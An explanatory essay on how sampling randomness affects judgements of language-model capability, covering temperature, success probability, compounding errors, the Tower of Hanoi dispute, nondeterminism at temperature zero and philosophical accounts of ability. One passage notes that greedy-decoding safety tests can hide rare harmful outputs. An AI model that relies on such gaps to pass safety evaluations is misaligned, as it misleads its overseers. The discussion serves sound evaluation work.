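# Random Failure and Model Capability: What One Wrong Answer Shows and What It Does Not

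## What does it mean that a model's answer is a random draw?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do AI agents that write software or search the web. In ordinary use, the model picks each piece of its output partly by chance, so a user who asks it the same question twice may get differently worded answers, and sometimes one is right and the other wrong.

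This makes it hard to say what a model can do. A pocket calculator that gets a sum wrong will get it wrong every time, so one test is enough to show whether it can do that sum. One test of a language model shows only one of several possible results. People still often conclude from a single trial that a model can do a task because it succeeded once, or that it can't because it failed once. Both inferences are hasty, for reasons that depend on where the chance comes in.

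### From a prompt to probabilities

Language models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens it can produce, usually many thousands. The user supplies text called the prompt. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes how a trained neural network uses the prompt and any tokens already generated to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next, but logits are not yet probabilities because they can be negative and do not add up to one.

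A formula named softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the probability of drawing that token next is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary makes the values add up to one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that, because of that sum, the probability of any token depends on the scores of all the others. $T$ is the temperature, a setting the user or developer chooses to make the draw more or less random.

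Suppose the prompt is "17 + 25 =" and the vocabulary has only four tokens, with the scores in the second column below. The right answer, 42, has the highest score. The second highest is 32, the result of forgetting to carry the one.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 3 | 86.5% | 64.4% | 45.5% |
| 32 | 2 | 11.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| 43 | 1 | 1.6% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
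| 41 | 0 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 10.2% |

The model's scores are the same at every temperature. At a temperature of 1, the softmax uses them unchanged. A lower temperature stretches the gaps between them, so more of the probability goes to the highest-scoring token, and a higher one shrinks the gaps. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), all tokens become equally likely as the temperature rises without bound, and all the probability goes to the most probable token as it falls towards zero. The formula would divide by zero at exactly zero, so "temperature zero" in practice means greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), "Paris" has a probability of 0.92 after the prompt "The capital of France is...", and greedy decoding always selects it.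 At a temperature of 1, the same model would continue with some other token in 8% of draws.

At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of being drawn. A vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, so the tiny probabilities of implausible ones can add up. In an example from *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, so the chance of drawing at least one over 500 tokens is $1 - 0.97^{500}$, or nearly 1. Developers therefore often exclude the least probable tokens before drawing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) defines top-*k* sampling as keeping only the *k* most probable tokens, and nucleus or top-*p* sampling as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold (this *p* is not the success probability discussed below). *Large Language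 Models*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, illustrates the difference with exaggerated examples. Greedy decoding continues "The city of Paris is" with "the capital of France", nucleus sampling continues it with a remark about architecture, and sampling from the full distribution continues it with "accordion Tuesday gravel".

### From one token to a whole answer

Each pass through the network yields one token. The software appends that token to the text, runs the network on the longer text to get new scores, and draws again. The loop ends when the software draws a special end-of-text token or the output reaches a length limit. A short factual reply takes a few rounds, and a long program takes thousands.

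Since each draw changes the text on which later draws depend, two runs that part ways at one token can end up far apart. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it, as *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, sets out:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \dots \times P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

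Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, but it may not find the most probable answer. Suppose that, given the prompt, an answer can start with token X, with probability 0.6, or token Y, with probability 0.4. If the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after X and 0.9 after Y, then the most probable answer starting with X has probability 0.30, and the most probable one starting with Y has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding takes X at the first step, so it misses the more probable answer.

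### Attempts and success probability

An attempt is one complete try by a model at a task, under fixed settings. The settings include the wording of the prompt, the temperature, and any tools or surrounding software that the model has to work with. Evaluators also speak of a run or a sample. The success probability, *p*, is the chance that one attempt at a given task succeeds under those settings. For a question that the model answers in text, it is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that count as correct:

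$$p = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} P(y \mid \text{prompt})$$

The probabilities of "42", "forty-two" and "The sum is 42" all count toward *p* if the grader accepts those answers. When a model uses tools such as web search, *p* also reflects randomness from outside the model.

Nobody can add up this sum directly for all but very short answers, because there are far too many possible texts, but an evaluator can repeat the attempt and count the successes. *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference* (2025) does this with models that answer questions about images. It puts the same question to a model a fixed number of times, has a second language model grade each answer against the correct one, and averages the grades. If every grade is either 1 for right or 0 for wrong, the average is the observed success rate, which estimates *p*. The estimate can be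 no better than the grading, and it is rough when there are few attempts.

A success probability depends on the model, the task and the settings. In the sum above, *p* is 64.4% at a temperature of 1 and 45.5% at a temperature of 2, while greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) gives 42 every time. If the two top scores were swapped, so that 32 had a score of 3 and 42 a score of 2, greedy decoding would fail on every attempt, but sampling at a temperature of 1 would still produce the right answer about 24% of the time. An evaluator who tested only at temperature zero would never see the model succeed, however many times they repeated the test.

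Something like this seems to have happened in the early arguments over GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A commenter in the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* argued that some of the reported failures came from prompts on which greedy decoding always gives a wrong answer, although sampling several answers and ranking them would give the right one almost every time. He offered no counts. GPT-3's particular mistakes matter little now that the model is obsolete, but the mechanism follows from arithmetic and applies to any model that works by scoring tokens.

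One failure does not prove that *p* is zero or close to it. A model with a success probability of 90% fails one attempt in ten on average, and someone who sees only a failed attempt cannot tell it from a model that never succeeds. Nor does one success prove that *p* is high. A model with a success probability of 2% has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts, and blind guessing answers a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions correctly on average.

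Selective sharing makes both errors worse. The same commenter said that people like to share good samples and that critics like to share bad ones even more. A reader who sees one striking transcript usually doesn't know how many others its author threw away.

### Two models with the same score

Developers compare models on standard sets of tasks called benchmarks, and usually report the result as a single figure, either the share of tasks a model solved or its average success rate. That figure can be accurate and still leave out what a user most needs to know.

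An imaginary model A has a 50% chance of success on every task, and each attempt is independent of the last, like a coin toss. An imaginary model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half. Both average 50%. On a test of 100 tasks with one attempt each, B scores exactly 50 and A scores 50 give or take about 5, so nobody could distinguish them by their scores.

Repeated attempts separate them quickly. The chance that A fails a task *k* times in a row is $0.5^k$, so its chance of succeeding at least once is $1 - 0.5^k$. Its chance of succeeding every time is also $0.5^k$. For ten attempts, $0.5^{10}$ is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%.

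| Attempts per task | A: solved at least once | A: solved every time | B: solved at least once | B: solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |

After ten attempts at each task, A has solved practically everything at least once and practically nothing every time. B stands where it stood after the first attempt. (Evaluators write the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as pass@*k*.)

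Which model is better depends on the work. If a user can easily check answers, as a programmer can by running tests on code, A is far more useful, because the user can retry until an answer passes, which takes two attempts on average, and eventually complete every task. If nobody checks the output, A is risky on every task, since any given result is as likely to be wrong as right. B fails on the same tasks each time, so once its owner has found out which half it can do, that half needs no supervision.

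An observer who concludes from one failure that a model can't do a task would be wrong about A, which solves the task half the time, but right about B. One success would justify trusting B with that task from then on, but not A. A single attempt looks the same in both cases, so the observer can't use it to determine which case he is in. Real models may not resemble either extreme, since the success probability can differ from one task to the next.

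### Branwen's maxim

The best-known warning against reading too much into a failure comes from Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning and statistics. On 17 July 2020, he posted a "reminder" for GPT-3 users on Twitter: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence" (Gwern, 2020). He added that the prompt and sampling settings matter a great deal. He said that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he eventually found a combination that worked, and he concluded that the failure had been his own.

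This is the earliest known dated statement of the maxim, though probably not the first. He called it a reminder and put it in quotation marks, which suggests that the sentence was already in use. A participant in the MetaFilter discussion *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020) quoted it the next day. *Epigrams*, a page on Gwern's website, includes a milder version, with "show" in place of "prove", among sayings that he describes as not necessarily his own. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had used the same pattern decades earlier when he remarked that testing a program can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

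The word "sampling" covers two different reasons for caution. Another draw under the same settings may succeed where the last one failed, and a different prompt or temperature produces a different set of probabilities, and so a different *p*. *GPT-3* (2020), another post of the same month, argues that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work. The post reports running four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story, five times each. Repeating each prompt lets a reader tell the effect of the wording from chance. Gwern's evidence was weaker, since he did not say how many prompts he had tried or how often the successful ones worked.

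Both halves of the maxim are open to challenge. A single success may be a lucky guess, in which case it is unclear what knowledge it shows. And because nobody can try every prompt and setting, anyone who takes the maxim strictly could never say that a model is unable to do a task. *Epigrams* also lists a statistical saying that conflicts with the maxim: "Absence of evidence is evidence of absence." Ten failures in a row are strong evidence against a *p* of 50%, because a model with that chance of success would produce them only 1 time in 1,024. A model with a 1% chance of success, however, would fail all ten times about 90% of the time.

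## Why does a model that can answer correctly sometimes answer wrongly?

If a model fails one attempt in ten at a question, it gives a tenth of its probability to wrong answers. Random sampling reveals that share but doesn't explain why a model that gives most of its probability to the right answer gives any to wrong ones. It does so partly because of what training rewards and partly because of limits on what a finite network can learn. On long tasks, small chances of error also add up.

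### What training rewards

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token of existing text, largely from the internet. As *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the network's parameters (the stored numbers that determine those probabilities) to make that token more probable next time.

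These adjustments lower a quantity named the cross-entropy loss. For a single prediction, the loss is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. It is zero when $P$ is 1, and it grows without limit as $P$ approaches zero. If the same words occur many times in the training text, and token $i$ follows them in a fraction $q_i$ of cases, the average loss is

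$$L = -\sum_i q_i \ln P(i)$$

Suppose three quarters of the pages that list a mountain's height give 1,611 metres and the rest give 1,622. The table shows the average loss for four models that split probability differently between the two figures.

| Probability of 1,611 | Probability of 1,622 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.562 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.655 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.159 |

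The loss is lowest for the model that copies the frequencies in the data. This holds for any frequencies and any number of tokens, because the loss splits into two parts:

$$L = H(q) + D_{KL}(q \,\|\, P)$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the data, which depends only on how mixed the text is, so the model can't change it. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the data's frequencies and the model's probabilities. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical.

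Nothing in the formula depends on which height is correct. Even if 1,611 is correct, a model that always gave it would have an infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to a number that a quarter of the pages contain. So even a perfectly trained model of unlimited size would vary its answers if the text it was trained on disagreed.

A test using the height of a real mountain shows the pattern. An official survey record from 2016, based on GPS measurements, puts Mount Bartle Frere in Queensland, Australia, at 1,611 metres. Some government websites still give an older figure of 1,622 metres. The tester gave several OpenAI models the prompt "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is" and looked at the probabilities of the digits after "1,". In GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older model, "611" had a probability of 75.29% and "622" had 23.68%. In GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the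 probabilities were 99.3% and 0.7%, and all other tokens together had about 0.001%.

The tester then sent the question to GPT-4o 500 times at a temperature of 1. The model answered 1,611 in 494 attempts and the outdated 1,622 in the other 6. If each attempt has a 0.7% chance of giving the outdated answer, the expected number in 500 attempts is 3.5, and six or more would occur about one time in seven. The count is therefore consistent with the stated probabilities.

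All six errors gave the one wrong height that websites repeat. The test can't show that the models' probabilities exactly match how often each height occurs in the training data, because nobody outside OpenAI can count those occurrences. OpenAI also trained these models further after the prediction stage, which may have changed the probabilities.

The balance between the two figures was also easy to upset. When the tester put the sentence "There is $1,622 in my bank account" before the question, the probability of "622" in GPT-4o rose to 67.9%. (Failures that come from the prompt are a separate problem from chance, and repeating the same prompt doesn't remove them.)

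### Improbable answers

A model can get a long multiplication wrong even though hardly anyone disputes the answer, so contradictory web pages can't explain the error. A network that matched the frequencies in its training data exactly would put nearly all its probability on the right digits, but real networks only approximate those frequencies. They have a limited number of parameters, and most prompts they receive never occurred in training, so they have to base their probabilities on similar text. The softmax formula also never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

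McCoy and colleagues predicted that the errors of such a system would lean towards text that is common on the internet. They tested five models on 11 tasks, several of which follow a fixed rule, so the probability of the text should make no difference. In a shift cipher, for example, each letter stands for the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so the same steps decode any message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was improbable.

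Other tasks gave similar results. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the answer formed a probable sentence and 53% if it didn't. The probability of the input mattered less. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences and 11% of improbable ones in a cipher. How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 correctly translated 42% of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into a rare variant that is no more complicated.

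McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, and explicitly not that "LLMs can't do X". They used plain prompts and acknowledged that accuracy can rise a great deal when the model writes out intermediate steps first. Plain prompts are good enough for comparing two conditions, but showing that a model cannot do a task would require the best available prompt. An accuracy of 51% also does not show whether GPT-4 had about an even chance of decoding each message or would always decode about half of them and always fail on the rest.

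GPT-4 is long out of date. Many newer systems are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long series of intermediate steps (often called "thinking") before they answer. Some of them still have a related habit. In May 2026, Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, reported on more than a hundred model variants that had to count the identical symbols in a row. They gave each model 16 rows of random length within a range and moved on to longer rows while its error stayed below 5%.

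The models counted exactly up to some limit and then failed abruptly. Past that limit, they often answered with round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far from them, and 500 was the most common wrong answer. Reasoning versions of the same models often used several times as many tokens as the ordinary versions, but their limits were only slightly higher or even lower.

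This resembles the bias towards common text, but Dai and Fan explain it differently. In their view, a model counts by passing through a limited number of internal states, much as a child counts on its fingers, and guesses when it runs out of states. They examined the internal workings of Gemma 3 27B, an open model that made its first error at 27 symbols. As the count neared the limit, the correct number's lead over other numbers shrank, and beyond the limit the correct number could fall behind. Unlucky draws therefore don't explain these errors, because a counting model's success probability is close to 1 below the limit, and beyond it a wrong number may be the most probable answer. The study doesn't repeat the cipher test, so it can't show how far reasoning has reduced the effect McCoy and colleagues found.

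### Long tasks

A success probability that looks excellent for one step can be poor for a whole task. If every step fails with probability $e$, independently of the others, and any error spoils the result, then the chance of completing $n$ steps is

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n$$

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
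| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

A model with an error rate of 1% per step fails nearly two out of three tasks that take 100 steps. Someone who watches it fail may conclude that it lacks some ability, although it can do each of the steps.

In March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this arithmetic to argue against language models in general. At a debate at New York University, he showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means generating text token by token). He argued that any token may lead the answer off course, so the chance that an answer is still correct shrinks exponentially as it gets longer.

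The formula is sound, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states two assumptions behind it. The first is that the error rate stays constant throughout the task and errors are independent of each other. The second is that the model never corrects itself, so a single error makes the whole task fail. A model that checks its working, or runs the program it has written, may notice a mistake and repair it. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, an error rate of 1% effectively falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The result also depends on what counts as a step. A thousand-token answer doesn't contain a thousand chances to fail, since most sentences have many acceptable wordings.

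Sinha and colleagues also turn the formula round. If $p$ is now the chance of getting one step right, the number of steps at which the chance of success drops to $s$ is

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For even odds of success ($s = 0.5$), this gives 69 steps when $p$ is 99% and 693 steps when $p$ is 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show up on a test of short questions, makes the model's longest feasible task ten times as long. LeCun used this compounding as an argument against language models, but it also means that small improvements have large effects.

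Sinha and colleagues then tested whether real models behave like the formula. They chose a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge, so that any failure had to come from carrying out the steps. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, which had to answer without intermediate steps, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

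The error rate rose as the task went on. To test whether this was due to the length of the conversation or the errors already in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled the share of mistakes. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had become somewhat less accurate. The more errors the researchers inserted, the more often models of every size made mistakes. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. One might expect it from a system that has learned to continue text in the style in which it began.

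Each error made further errors more likely, so one of LeCun's assumptions was too optimistic for these models. But reasoning models did not show this effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on had stable accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training had rewarded these models for correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. The software also removed the thinking from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier history helped ordinary models too, but telling them to check their answers did not fully fix the problem.

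In a last experiment, the models received all the words at once, and the researchers looked for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 and three other models that answered directly couldn't get beyond six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, reached more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps. These are 2025 models on an artificial task, and a model could add up parts of the list separately and combine them, so the steps don't have to form a single chain. But the experiment shows that exponential decay sets no fixed limit on length, because how far a model gets depends on its error rate, which differs greatly between models.

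### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A few months earlier, a dispute about long tasks had reached millions of people on social media. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), published by Apple researchers in June, compares reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on puzzles of adjustable size. One of these is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for intermediate moves and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks, this takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves.

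In *The Illusion of Thinking*, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles while using fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. The paper concludes that thinking postpones this collapse but that reasoning models eventually run into "the same fundamental limitations."

A more ordinary explanation is that errors compound. The table shows the chance of a flawless solution from a model that knows the method perfectly but occasionally slips.

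| Disks | Fewest moves | Flawless at 99.9% accuracy per move | Flawless at 99.99% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88.1% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 35.9% | 90.3% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.03% | 44.1% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0% | 3.8% |

Sinha and colleagues think the Apple results suggest that the models had the right plan but failed to carry it out, because the models followed the correct procedure for many moves before going wrong. The researchers' own evidence comes from addition tasks, though, and they didn't rerun the puzzles.

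Output limits may also explain some of the failures. One critic estimated that a model needed about ten tokens to write down a move, and the models he considered had limits of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, including thinking. Fourteen disks take 16,383 moves, or more than 160,000 tokens, so all of these models would score zero at that size, however well they reasoned. When he reran the puzzle, the models tended to stop writing out every move at around 9 to 11 disks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus according to its acknowledgements, adds that some of the puzzles had no solution. It also argues that the length of a solution is a poor guide to its difficulty, and that evaluators should accept answers in forms other than a full list of moves.

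The output limit can't explain every failure. Another puzzle in the Apple study, about getting people across a river in a small boat, has a much shorter solution. One reader solved a version with three pairs of people by hand in a little over ten minutes, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed when he tried them on it. He suspected that they had trained on versions with slightly different rules. But he gave each model only a couple of attempts, too few to rule out bad luck.

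The technical dispute reflected a disagreement about what it means to be able to do something. Defenders of the Apple study argued that a system that is given instructions and doesn't follow them can't carry out a sequence of logical steps. Critics answered that a system can fail to do something in one test and still be able to do it. The Apple results are good evidence that, in mid-2025, nobody could rely on these models to write out thousands of moves without a mistake, but weak evidence that the models lacked the method, because a model that had the method would also have failed if it had a small error rate or too little room to write.

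### Greedy decoding as a test of ability

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes decoding greedy, stops the random draws but removes only some of the wrong answers. On the plain question about Mount Bartle Frere, greedy decoding would have given the correct height every time, but with the bank balance in the prompt, it would have given the outdated height every time. It pushes each task's success probability to 0 or 1, so a model that used to succeed half the time on everything may always succeed on some tasks and never on others. Greedy decoding also doesn't remove the errors of long tasks. Sinha and colleagues found the same trends in their running-total experiment at different temperatures.

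*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, January 2026) argues broadly against relying on greedy decoding. Its example is a model that gives the right label in 60% of random draws but the wrong one under greedy decoding, because one wording of the wrong label happens to be the most probable. A majority vote over nine random draws would give the right label 73% of the time.

To see how often a model that can answer correctly answers wrongly, researchers kept the models and prompts the same and varied only how tokens were chosen. In one experiment, open models labelled online reviews and comments for sentiment and sarcasm after seeing four or eight examples. Each text got one label from greedy decoding and another from taking the most frequent label among 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7. For most models, the greedy label was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than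 the most frequent label. The strongest model, LLaMA-3 70B, gained only about 5 points from sampling on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm.

In another experiment, models had to summarize news articles while meeting requirements on length, content and style. With greedy decoding, LLaMA-3 met all the requirements in 48% of cases and Mixtral-8×22B in 49%. When the researchers sampled eight summaries and kept the best, the rates rose to 64% and 68%. For Phi-2, a much smaller model, the rate rose only from 30% to 35%.

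These comparisons exaggerate how much randomness contributes. Part of the gain comes from voting, because sixteen answers with a vote are compared with a single answer. In the summary experiment, the selection used the same kinds of scores that later determined success, including similarity to a human-written reference summary. A user without such a reference couldn't choose as well. In another experiment, which tested how well models handle reworded questions, greedy decoding was slightly more robust than sampling for a few combinations of model and task.

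The results on reasoning deserve still less weight. Joshi and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill answered 67% of questions correctly under greedy decoding and 82% with 16 samples, averaged over two sets of arithmetic problems and one of yes-or-no questions. But the caption calls these figures "simulated", so they can't be treated as measurements. One of the graphs for the sentiment and sarcasm experiment is also labelled "Placeholder", which is a reason to treat the paper's other numbers as provisional. Even if the reasoning figures were real, the 82% counts a question as solved when any of the 16 attempts is right, and random guessing would almost certainly get a yes-or-no question right at least once in 16 attempts.

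Greedy decoding can hide what a model does under sampling because it always picks the most probable next token. Joshi and colleagues point out that this also affects tests for dangerous behaviour. If the most probable reply to a harmful request is a refusal, greedy decoding makes the model look perfectly safe. But if each random draw has a 1% chance of producing the harmful text, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 draws will produce it.

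### Variation at temperature zero

Even greedy decoding, which in theory always gives the same answer to the same prompt, often varies in practice because of how hardware does arithmetic. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they perform enormous numbers of additions for every token, many in parallel and not always in the same order.

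The rounding differences are tiny and usually harmless, because the highest-scoring token stays the highest. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A rounding difference can reverse their order. Greedy decoding then picks "butter", and the rest of the text may change as well.

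The order of the additions varies partly because companies' servers process many users' prompts together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, and the software may split up the calculations differently for different batch sizes. Joshi and colleagues report that in September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as a primary reason why most language model services give varying answers to identical prompts. A user who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get two different answers because the number of other people using the service has changed. Providers also sometimes replace a model with a newer version under the same name, which can change the answers from one week to the next.

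The effect on test results can be large. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which a model's accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between runs of the same test at temperature zero. The wording usually varied more than the final answers did. (How consistently AI agents perform from one run to the next is a larger question, since their tools and surroundings vary too.)

If a model answers a question correctly in eight of ten runs at temperature zero, the split reflects how close two tokens were to a tie and how the server happened to group its requests. The runs aren't draws from the model's probabilities, so they don't show that it would answer correctly 80% of the time under sampling.

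Engineers can remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations to add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size, and identical prompts then produced identical outputs. Such methods usually make the model slower, but they help anyone who needs to reproduce a bug or repeat an experiment exactly. They don't make the model more accurate, and the user with $1,622 in the bank would get the wrong height every time.

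## When does a success rate amount to an ability?

If a model succeeds at a task in 30% of attempts, it isn't obvious whether it can do the task. A chance of success above zero isn't enough to count as an ability. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), imagine a program, UNIFORM, that generates text one token at a time, as a language model does, but ignores the prompt and gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. UNIFORM therefore has some chance of producing any text a language model could produce. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has a 1 in 10 billion chance of answering a sum with the one right token and then stopping, and a 1 in $10^{2500}$ chance of writing out a particular 500-token proof. Harding and Sharadin conclude that hardly any claims about what UNIFORM can do are true.

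Having an ability doesn't require succeeding every time. A baseball player who gets a hit in three out of ten at-bats is an excellent batter, and a pianist who once lost her place in a piece can still play it.

Philosophers disagreed about the meaning of "can" long before language models existed, largely because the word matters in debates about free will. Three cases show how their accounts differ: a right answer from UNIFORM, a bullseye by someone who is hopeless at darts, and a good golfer's miss on an easy putt. Most people would say the golfer has the relevant ability and UNIFORM and the darts player don't.

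### Lucky hits and unlucky misses

The darts player comes from the British philosopher Anthony Kenny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), an article last revised in 2025, quotes his 1975 remark that such a player may hit the bull "once in a lifetime" and still lack the ability to hit it. Kenny was arguing against the idea that an ability is a kind of possibility. In most logics of possibility, whatever happens is possible:

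$$A \to \Diamond A$$

The diamond means "it is possible that". If abilities followed this rule, one bullseye would prove that the player can hit bullseyes, and one lucky answer would prove that UNIFORM can answer correctly.

Kenny's other example uses a pack of cards. Asked for a card that is either red or black, anyone can pick one out. But someone who can't see the faces is unable to pick out a red card on request, and equally unable to pick out a black one. That breaks another rule of possibility:

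$$\Diamond(A \lor B) \to (\Diamond A \lor \Diamond B)$$

If it is possible that A or B happens, then it is possible that A happens or possible that B happens. Abilities don't follow this rule, and success rates show why. A person drawing a card at random from a standard deck always succeeds at drawing a red or black card, but succeeds only half the time at drawing a red card, and half the time at drawing a black one. If an ability requires a success rate above 50%, the person is able to draw a red or black card, but is not able to draw a red card and is not able to draw a black one.

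It still sounds odd to tell a player who has just hit the bullseye that she couldn't have hit it. *Abilities and Success* traces this oddness to two plausible principles: that anyone who did something was able to do it, and that "can't" implies "won't". But it finds counterexamples in cases like Kenny's, where the person has too little control over the result.

The philosopher Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability, which removes some of the oddness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it in the simple sense, but an intentional ability also requires some control over the outcome. Someone who argues "the model did it, so it can do it" is right in the simple sense, but the same argument would work for UNIFORM. Harding and Sharadin think that evaluators who ask about a model's capabilities want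 to know something other than whether it has this simple ability.

An example from "Ifs and Cans", a 1956 lecture by the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, published in his *Philosophical Papers* (1961), raises the opposite problem. A golfer misses a very short putt and is annoyed with himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in exactly the conditions in which he missed, not in better weather or on a smoother green.

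In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a person's mind equips them to do, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. Chomsky was mainly concerned with language, but Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction more widely. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He may misjudge a vase in a dim room or when distracted, but he still has the ability. On this view, the golfer's performance fell short of his competence, while UNIFORM has no competence behind its lucky answer.

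Observers can't use the distinction between competence and performance alone to decide which explanation is right in a given case, since a model's defender could blame every failure on performance while a critic attributed every success to luck. To settle this, they would need a way to detect competence that doesn't depend on a single result.

### The conditional analysis

According to the conditional analysis, a traditional account of ability, someone has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. This allows for abilities that people aren't using, so a swimmer sitting on the beach can still swim. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace the idea to David Hume in 1748 and report that it was popular until Austin and the American philosopher Keith Lehrer criticized it.

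The missed putt is a counterexample to the analysis. The golfer tried and missed, so it is false that he would have holed the putt if he had tried. The darts player presents the opposite problem, because he tried and succeeded on his one lucky throw. For those two occasions, the analysis wrongly implies that the golfer lacked the ability and the darts player had it.

Defenders of the analysis can reply that it concerns only specific abilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racket and ball has the specific ability to serve. When she is miles from a court, she has only the general ability. Defenders could then say that the golfer lacked the specific ability to hole that putt but has the general ability to hole putts like it. This reply preserves the analysis but doesn't explain general abilities, which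 Harding and Sharadin want to explain. Evaluators, too, usually want to know about a general ability, such as whether a model can add, rather than whether it will get the next sum right.

In Lehrer's counterexample, a man has a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one from the bowl if he chose to, so the conditional is true of him. But he can't bring himself to make that choice, so he is unable to take one. The same difficulty arises with models that developers have trained to refuse certain requests.

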